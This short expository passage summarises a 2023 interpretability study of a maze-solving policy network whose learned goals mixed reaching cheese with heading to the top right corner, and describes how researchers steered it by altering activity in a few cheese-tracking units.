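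A single rival goal may not fully explain an agent's failures. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Ulisse Mini and colleagues examined a network that had learned to guide a mouse to cheese in the top right part of a maze. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner, depending on the maze. They found that 11 of the many parts in one layer of the network tracked where the cheese was. By changing the activity in these parts, they could often draw the mouse towards a place they had chosen. The network had learned something about pursuing cheese, even though it also directed the mouse to the corner. An observer who saw the mouse walk past the cheese in one maze would have been wrong to conclude that cheese had no influence on where it went.
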